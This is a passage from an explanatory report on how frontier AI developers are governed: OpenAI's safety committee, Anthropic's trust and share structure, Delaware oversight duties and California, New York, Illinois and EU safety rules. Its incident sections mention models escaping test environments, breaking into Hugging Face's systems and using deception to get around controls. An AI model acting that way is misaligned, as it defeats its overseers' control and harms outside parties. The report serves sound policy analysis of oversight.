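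| Committee can halt a release | Compliant |
| Company supplies staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant |
| Second nonprofit-only director within a year | Undecided, with weeks left to comply |
| Majority of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| Company publishes a mission report at least once a year | Undecided; OpenAI had not published one |

These are a critic's judgments, and several depend on guesses about what OpenAI has kept private. OpenAI's first annual report could settle some of the questions. The first anniversary of the restructuring fell in late October 2026, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in that report when the committee had delayed releases, what resources it had, and how the company told it about safety incidents.

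### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no rule that excludes financial considerations from safety decisions. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. They could delay a profitable model, and the company warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt its share price.

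Anthropic instead gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, the power to elect and remove four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust is meant to have five trustees, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic's founders helped choose the original group. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, described the design to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

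Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, a day after trading began, that its share sale had closed. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion before costs, and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic has five classes of share, and the classes with the most power over the board carry no right to the profits.

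| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
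| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and to shareholder proposals generally. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute it. Each founder has one vote inside the Founder LLC, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority directs the whole block, so four founders can decide most shareholder votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders vote, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

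This shields Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, but the founders still have a financial interest in the company. The Class F share may have no monetary value, but the amended prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion. The founders have reportedly pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal financial incentive but still leaves each with a fortune that depends on the company.

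### Who can overrule the trust

People have doubted the independence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for years because it can be bypassed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an original design that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a failsafe to protect stockholders against the trustees, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

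Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees, whose Class E shares are meant for voting on limited matters like this. If this has replaced the stockholders' failsafe, Anthropic has taken the override away from outside investors, who might want to protect their returns, and given it to the people the trust is supposed to oversee. The change has some merit, since employees understand the models and some joined because of Anthropic's safety promises, but they also work for the chief executive and own shares.

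The trust agreement is not public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found that, under the company's charter before the listing, even a supermajority of shareholders could not convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. loops inferred that any procedure for dissolving the trust must be in the unpublished agreement. Stokel-Walker writes that changes to the structure would need substantial agreement from several parties, which is somewhat encouraging. But the trustees' independence depends heavily on when others can overrule them, and Anthropic could reassure people by publishing the agreement.

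Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, an arrangement companies once favoured because it makes hostile takeovers harder. For now, the trust shares control with founders who have worked together for years, so it will probably have the most power after they have gone.

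### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. The trust elected both of them, so neither owes his seat to the founders. Narasimhan has relevant experience with regulated products that can kill people. But nobody on the committee has a background like Kolter's, and Mowshowitz regards the trust, too, as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Overseers without technical expertise need good independent advice, especially when even specialists are unsure how to read the evidence, as METR found with Anthropic's AI research threshold.

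The board is less independent in other respects. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from some of the exchange's rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. This probably changes little in practice, because the founders' votes will normally decide who fills the three seats outside the trust's control.

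It is also unclear how a release would come before the board. Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such decisions. Under Anthropic's safety policy, directors normally receive a Risk Report only after management has approved it.

The safety policy gives the trust some powers that do not depend on directors. The trust can refuse a Risk Report that relies mainly on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. It can also demand an outside review of a report on a model past the AI research threshold if the public version omits too much. Anthropic says it has met that threshold, so the trustees should be able to demand such a review. A review would give them better evidence than management's word, but it would not by itself stop a release.

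### If the trust objects and the chief executive refuses

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a Risk Report, and they plan to release a new model in a week. The trustees read the report, decide the model is too dangerous, and ask Amodei to hold it back, but he refuses.

The trustees can veto a release only if Anthropic justifies it mainly by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, because the policy then requires the trust's approval. Popular AI reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that the filing gives the trust no direct power to dismiss Amodei.

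The trustees must then persuade the four directors they elected. Those directors have to use their own judgment and balance the company's three sets of interests, so the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. If all four agree with the trust, they can outvote the other three. The board can then order Amodei to hold the model back and replace him if he disobeys.

If the trustees leave a board seat vacant, they could lose the power to overrule the chief executive. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and under the charter at the time the chief executive broke ties. If the three trust directors had voted against the other three, Amodei would have had the deciding vote on his own refusal. Anthropic may have removed the rule or filled the seat when it listed its shares, and the post that describes the rule predicted further amendments.

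If the seat is full and one trust director sides with Amodei, the trust loses by four votes to three. It can remove that director and elect another, but it has to find someone qualified who is willing to join a public company's board during a fight with its chief executive, which could easily take more than a week. Anthropic can withdraw a model that it runs on its own systems, so a late victory would still help, but it would not undo what users had already done with the model.

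The founders' 50.1% does not let them vote out the trust's directors, but if Mowshowitz is right, they could overrule the trust with the employees' support. Most existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and employees could sell only up to a tenth of their holdings at once. For the next few months, many of the people deciding whether to back the trustees would therefore own shares that might fall sharply if the trustees won. A staff revolt could also bring back a dismissed chief executive without a formal vote, as one helped to do at OpenAI.

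A dispute would probably end in a compromise before a vote. A chief executive who expects to lose the board might agree to a month's delay, and trustees who expect the staff to side against them might settle for extra safeguards. Formal powers matter largely because both sides know what would happen if they failed to agree.

OpenAI's procedure would be much shorter. If Altman refused to stop a release, the Safety and Security Committee could require the company to halt it without winning a vote of the company's board. If the company went ahead anyway, it would be breaking terms it had agreed with two attorneys general. The Foundation could then remove the company's directors, although most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board and would be removing themselves or their colleagues.

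OpenAI's arrangement is better for an urgent danger because the committee can act on the release directly. Anthropic's trustees have fewer conflicts of interest, but they have to act through other people. Anthropic could largely fix this by letting the trust, or a committee whose members it elects, suspend a release for a fixed period while the board considers it. The trust would not need to run the company, and the founders could still argue their case.

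### The White House Accord

Most frontier developers have neither a trust like Anthropic's nor a nonprofit like OpenAI's above them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on how the companies should police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

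Anthropic and OpenAI would need to change little to have the committee the accord calls for. OpenAI has had one since 2024, and Anthropic's October prospectus, filed four weeks after the signing, lists Narasimhan and Liddell as members of its own. The accord would require more change at companies whose directors answer mainly to a dominant founder or to ordinary shareholders.

Shareholders have not always been able to force a company to deal with a danger. The Straits Times reports that activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. A committee of directors could have pressed the point between meetings, with access to internal documents that the activists lacked. But if the chief executive could replace its members, doing so would have taken unusual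 courage. The accord would be more useful if each company had to disclose who appoints and removes the members of its committee, and whether they can delay a release without the chief executive's consent.

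## The duty of oversight in company law

Delaware's duty of oversight covers how company leaders set up reporting systems and respond to warnings. Directors who fail to press a chief executive about a serious danger may already be breaching it. The duty binds the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware companies. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that it fills the gap left by the lack of an AI statute. Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges could affect most large American companies without waiting for Congress to act.

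A common view is that shareholders hardly ever win oversight claims. Lawyers still repeat an old judicial description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) does. Directors breach the duty only if they behave very badly, and shareholders usually have to show that behavior before they see most of the evidence.

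### How judges built the duty

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court decided that directors did not have to run a "system of espionage" on employees they had no reason to suspect. Allen (1996) was stricter in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, writing that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. Federal investigators had spent four years on Caremark, a health care company whose employees allegedly paid for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients, and shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. Allen, who headed Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, went beyond the question before him, which was only whether a settlement was fair.

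Ten years later the state's Supreme Court adopted his standard in a case about a bank. AmSouth's staff had opened accounts for two men running a Ponzi scheme, and the bank failed to report its suspicions to the government on time. It paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Regulators found that its anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight", yet the directors won. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, writing for the court, set out two ways to breach the duty:

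- directors utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls;
- directors set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they do not learn of problems that need their attention.

Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, which here means knowing they had a duty and choosing not to perform it. Even gross negligence is not enough. The shareholders who sued AmSouth's board conceded that it had seen no red flags, and they could not show that it had never tried to set up a reporting system. An outside reviewer's finding that a safety programme is inadequate therefore does not show that the company's directors breached the duty.

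*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders more hope. Blue Bell Creameries, a private company, sold only ice cream. In 2015 some of it was found to contain listeria bacteria, and three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the board's minutes for that year allegedly never mentioned them.

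The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only one food, and the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system of its own for monitoring safety. Safety procedures at lower levels of the company were not enough to meet the board's duty.

In 2021 a judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors to proceed after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, takes the case to mean that a board must organise its oversight around the company's central safety risks.

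The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty to officers, partly because directors depend on day-to-day managers for timely information. Shareholders accused one officer, David Fairhurst, of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. His job, according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*, was to provide a "safe and respectful workplace". The judge held that officers must set up information systems within their own area and either deal with red flags or report them upward.

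A named safety executive, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's head of preparedness, could not defend keeping quiet about a dangerous test result by arguing that only directors owe a duty of oversight. But the executive would be liable only if they had also acted in bad faith. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023) explains that the court in McDonald's dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023 because criticising their response to the harassment did not show bad faith. The remaining claims were also dismissed, so the litigation that extended the duty to officers ended without a judgment against anyone.

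### Who can sue

Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder who thinks they have breached it can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company. Because a board normally decides whether its company sues anyone, the shareholder must first ask the board to act or show that the directors could not judge the request impartially. Shareholders commonly argue that the directors could not be impartial because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. They must support this argument with specific facts at the start of the case, before the other side has to hand over its documents.

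Shareholders get round this by using Section 220 of Delaware's company statute, which lets them inspect certain company records. The Blue Bell shareholder obtained the minutes this way, and what was missing from them helped his case.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, for requests made after 17 February that year. Shareholders can now generally see formal documents, such as minutes and the papers that directors received, but must show a compelling need to get much more. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) asks whether courts will apply that exception so often that the new limit has little effect. If they do not, a shareholder could still bring a case like Blue Bell's, which relied on what was missing from the board's papers. It would be much harder to show that a safety officer had hidden a bad result, since the proof would probably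 be in emails and chat messages.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 legislation in February 2026, but this did not settle the dispute over records. The challenge concerned other sections, which protect certain transactions involving conflicts of interest (Hicks Johnson, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Statutory Safe Harbors for Conflict‑of‑Interest and Controller Transactions*).

Suits that survive these early stages can be expensive. Meta's shareholders claimed $8 billion from its directors and officers. The case reached trial in July 2025, and Yehonatan Shiman writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so. It settled for $190 million, less than 2.5% of the claim. The drug distributor Cencora's case settled for $111 million. Other directors can learn from these settlements what a suit may cost, but not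 what they would have to do to win one. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* quotes the view that oversight is still "an almost entirely theoretical source of liability", which a ruling after the Blue Bell trial could change.

The people harmed cannot sue under this duty. Blue Bell's directors owed nothing under company law to the families of those who died from its ice cream, and a successful shareholder suit would have paid the company. The families would have needed a different claim, such as wrongful death. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI already faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. The duty of oversight protects the public only to the extent that harming people costs the company money. A release that hurts thousands of people but leads to few fines or lawsuits might leave shareholders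 with almost nothing to recover.

### What a company can excuse

Delaware lets companies use their charters to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. Holland treated bad-faith failures of oversight as a breach of loyalty, which no charter can excuse. Since 2022, charters have also been able to exempt officers, though less broadly.

| What went wrong | Can the charter excuse a director? | Can the charter excuse an officer? |
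|---|---|---|
| Carelessness, in a suit on the company's behalf | Yes | No |
| Carelessness, in a suit by shareholders for their own losses | Yes | Yes |
| Bad faith, including a breach of the duty of oversight | No | No |

Frankenreiter and Talley (2026) used language models to read corporate charters and found that only a small minority of eligible firms had adopted the new option for officers. Even among companies that went public after the change, most did not adopt it. A safety officer may therefore have less protection against a claim of carelessness than the directors who receive the officer's reports.

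Indemnity, where a company covers a director's costs, is different from excusing the director from liability. A Delaware company can pay the legal costs of a director who acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it generally cannot pay the judgment or settlement, because the company itself would receive that money. It can buy insurance that covers the director, and insurers usually pay for settlements. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has made a final finding of it. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before a judge decides whether they acted in bad faith, which helps explain why judges rarely decide that question.

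### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe a duty of oversight and a duty to balance competing interests. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure* (2026) explains that only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue over a failure to pursue the company's stated public benefit. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, and smaller investors can combine their holdings.

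Finding a shareholder with a reason to sue is harder. Someone who has just bought Anthropic shares is unlikely to sue the company for releasing a profitable model too soon, at least until the release goes wrong and the share price falls.

The directors also have a good defence. Anthropic tells investors that the law protects its board if it makes informed, disinterested decisions that consider investors, the public benefit and the people affected. Under Delaware's statute, a director who has no conflict of interest but gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith, unless the company's charter says otherwise. The charter can therefore excuse the mistake. Courts have rarely ruled on any of this. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the structure leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

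This leeway allows caution but does little to require it. Anthropic's directors could delay a model for six months with little fear of a suit over lost revenue, and they could probably release it just as safely if they had considered the danger. A board that had never asked for information about the danger would be in a weaker position, because it could hardly claim to have made an informed decision.

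OpenAI's directors have less discretion on safety and security, where they must consider only the company's mission. But someone with standing still has to sue them to enforce that duty. The OpenAI Foundation owns far more stock than it needs to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would be suing themselves.

The Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting their duties. That job falls mainly to state attorneys general, who protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. They are better suited to it than investors because they can act without owning shares or wanting the share price to rise. But they are busy elected officials who may not want to spend years suing one of the richest companies in their state.

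### A safety committee that never hears about test incidents

Suppose an AI developer has a board safety committee that meets every quarter. Before each release, the committee receives a summary of the model's test results, but it gets no reports on incidents during internal testing. Over six months, models escape their test environments twice. Engineers fix the faults and record them in a log that the head of safety reads. The third time, a model breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Customers leave, the share price falls, and a shareholder asks to see the board's records.

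The shareholder would first argue that the board had no reporting system. The directors would answer that they had a committee, regular meetings and test results, which is far from an utter failure. AmSouth's directors won even though their reporting system was flawed. The shareholder would point to Blue Bell, where managers also had procedures and the board also met. According to JD Supra, the Blue Bell ruling suggests that a court may infer a breach when regular reports to the board contain nothing on an "intrinsically critical" safety issue.

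Much would depend on how the judge described the missing subject. The directors would probably win if it was "safety", because the committee received reports on that. If it was "models acting outside human control", the committee received nothing, and the company would struggle to call the subject peripheral if its own safety framework listed it as a potential catastrophe. The shareholder has a decent chance of getting past the first stage, though less than in the Blue Bell case, because release tests cover some of the same dangers. The case would be much stronger if the minutes showed that a director had asked about incidents and then not followed up.

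The second argument, that the directors ignored red flags, looks weak because they did not know about the first two escapes and so could not have consciously disregarded them. Matera, however, thinks that signs of a broken monitoring system can be red flags, such as a falling number of alerts or a mismatch between what the system reports and what regulators or whistleblowers say. If the committee had read about the Hugging Face breach and then noticed that its own company never reported any incidents, it should have asked why. But news about a competitor is weaker evidence of bad faith than a letter from one of the company's own engineers.

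The head of safety is more exposed to liability, because they read the log and did not tell the board. Their silence was at worst negligence if they honestly thought the escapes were minor, but it would be bad faith if they were protecting a launch date. The shareholder would still have to explain why the board could not decide for itself whether to sue. Directors who knew nothing are unlikely to be liable and may well be judged impartial, so their ignorance could protect the head of safety as well as themselves.

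A company could avoid most of this at very little cost by sending the committee a list of incidents each quarter and recording its discussion in the minutes. The list and minutes would also create a record of warnings that shareholders could use against directors who did nothing about them.

### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Legal writers have therefore had to argue from older cases, and some draw stronger conclusions than others.

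Tiano, Rapoport and colleagues (2024), in *The Duty of Supervision in the Age of Generative AI*, warn that any director or executive of a public company who ignores AI's risks and fails to exploit its benefits could be held personally liable. The warning about benefits is hard to reconcile with the cases, since a board that is slow to adopt a useful technology may be making a poor business decision but is hardly acting in bad faith. Matera argues, more cautiously, that AI leaves the legal standard unchanged and mostly affects how directors prove good faith, through minutes, periodic reviews and clear rules on who reports problems to whom. He is writing mainly about companies that use AI to monitor themselves, which a developer may also do.

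The harder disagreement is over whether the duty covers dangerous but lawful conduct. Most successful oversight claims have involved regulated activities. Food regulators inspected Blue Bell's plants, and aviation regulators certified Boeing's aircraft. In 2009, by contrast, the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee its losses on subprime mortgages, because companies exist to take business risks. An AI developer could argue that releasing a powerful model is a similar business risk. That argument is unattractive when the people who might die are not investors, but the duty was never designed to protect people outside the company.

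*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues more broadly that directors may have to oversee a risk even if it involves no breach of law, provided that the company relies heavily on the technology, the risk is widespread, and non-binding standards point to a duty to act. The case it cites is weak support. Hackers had used software made by SolarWinds to attack the company's customers, and its shareholders lost their suit, partly because they had not shown that the directors let the company break the law. The judge did leave open the possibility of liability in an extreme case.

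A frontier developer might be that case, because it depends on AI for nearly everything it sells and its safety framework is a non-binding standard that it wrote itself. If a judge accepted the Safra Center's argument, shareholders would have more to use against a company with a detailed framework than against one that had published almost nothing. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark* points out that directors can look to rules on matters such as audit committees to avoid an "utter failure", but have no comparable baseline for AI.

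Legislation could settle much of this without any change in company law. Directors who knowingly let a company break the law already act in bad faith. If a statute required a developer to report dangerous incidents, directors who deliberately ignored that requirement could not claim to have taken an ordinary business risk.

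## Duties written into statute and regulation

California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. Each law also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so states can enforce commitments that used to be voluntary.

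California's lawmakers argue that voluntary promises are too uneven to rely on. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that the major developers had already published frameworks but complained that some developers were still not giving the government and the public enough information. Supporters also think one large state's law can have much of the effect of a national law. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* points out that most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states.

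Opponents worry about cost. Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states* quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, who called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards". Both complaints could be true of a law that demands a lot of paperwork without setting a standard of safety.

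Another complaint is that state rules conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, and the American Enterprise Institute's October 2026 report, *Regulating the Frontier*, compares the three states. So far the conflict is mild. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws use the same core template. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a developer can meet every deadline by reporting to all three states within 72 hours. That is manageable for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the heaviest duties begin. The complaint would be stronger if dozens of other states passed their own laws or if these three laws diverged. They could diverge because New York is giving a new office the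 power to write further rules.

A stronger objection is that legislation is too slow for a field whose safety tests keep changing. California's lawmakers mostly avoided this problem by letting each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. This keeps the law from going out of date, but it lets each company write the rules the state will enforce against it.

### What California asks of leaders

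SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in revenue must publish a framework describing how they "approach" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The subject most relevant to company leadership is "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the rest. A developer could meet this requirement by describing either a named safety executive with a veto or a committee with no fixed meeting schedule.

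The act requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

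The statute defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophe counts only if the deaths, injuries or damage exceed a high threshold. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the July breach of Hugging Face. To establish that duty, the state would have to show that the models used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that it happened outside a test designed to provoke deception. That argument might succeed, but the duty to report a break-in at another company shouldn't depend on it.

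The whistleblower rules do more to keep directors informed. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Engineers in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

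Large developers must also let these safety employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on its response. The company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee accuses. The exception helps with complaints about a chief executive, which are a gap in Anthropic's own safety policy. The quarterly reports also make it harder for a board to claim that it was not told about concerns.

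The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The act could still worry directors because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Breaking company policy can now also mean breaking the law, so directors who knowingly allow it risk a finding of bad faith.

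Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment and questioned whether a law based on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. Brookings views the act more favorably, arguing that its definition of catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. The text doesn't really support this, because lawmakers wrote in the findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no binding section requires it.

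### New York drops its senior personnel

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required each large developer to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the changes in March 2026. The replacement text, bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), omits the requirement.

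Developers must instead give the state a point of contact and two backups to receive official inquiries. A junior lawyer would qualify, because the law does not require the contact to know anything about the company's models or to have any say in their release.

The amendment removed or weakened other strong provisions. The original act barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could have broken this rule even if it had followed its own safety plan. The original also gave the attorney general access to the plan with almost no redactions, allowed courts to order a developer to change its conduct, and set fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million, and the section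 on violations no longer provides for court orders.

The original version also defined a safety incident more broadly. The definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the company's controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that a breach like the one involving Hugging Face was not a safety incident.

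In exchange, New York gained a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office will receive incident reports and can consider requiring more information after an incident. Large developers must pay for it. The department already regulates banks, and its cybersecurity rules require a bank's highest-ranking executive to sign an annual statement on compliance. It is unclear whether the RAISE Act lets the department require the same of executives at AI developers.

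New York's framework requirement is also slightly stricter than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, rather than how it approaches the subject. An attorney general could use those words against a developer whose published framework is short and general.

### Outside auditors in Illinois

Illinois adopted most of the same duties in July 2026 and added an annual audit by an independent third party. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, and developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from trusting developers' own accounts to verifying them.

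To find out whether a company followed its safety framework, the attorney general of California or New York has to rely largely on the company's own reports, a whistleblower or an investigation. An auditor can check every year, even when no one suspects a violation. A critical audit would also give directors a warning that would be embarrassing to ignore.

However, the developer hires the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Auditors also check whether the company complied with the law, which depends largely on what the company chose to put in its framework, so an auditor would have little to criticise if a developer promised very little and did it.

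### The European Union assigns the work

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the only current instrument of the five in the table below that goes inside the company and divides up responsibility. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its safety chapter commits signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

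- **Oversight:** a board committee, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- **Ownership:** executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing them.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks their work.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

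Under the Code, the executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. Anthropic combined the two roles when it made Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

A regulator who follows this model can ask a specific executive why a risk went unmanaged, and ask the executive's colleague why nobody noticed. But the Code lets the company choose these people, and the public may never learn their names. Fines fall on the company and can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Meta declined to sign the Code but still has to comply with the AI Act.

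| Instrument | Person, board or company? | What it requires of leaders |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Company | Must receive safety employees' anonymous disclosures at least quarterly |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Company, through senior personnel it had to designate | Designated personnel responsible for compliance |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Company; contacts only receive inquiries | No named role |
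| Illinois SB 315 | Company | No named role; annual outside audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Board-level body and executives, by role | Separate oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance |

### Why a fine can reward a thinner framework

Under the American laws, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by making fewer or vaguer promises. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will spend 2,000 hours trying to break a model's safeguards before release, and another promises only "appropriate testing". If both spend 1,800 hours and then release their models, the first has broken the law, while the second probably has not.

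Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

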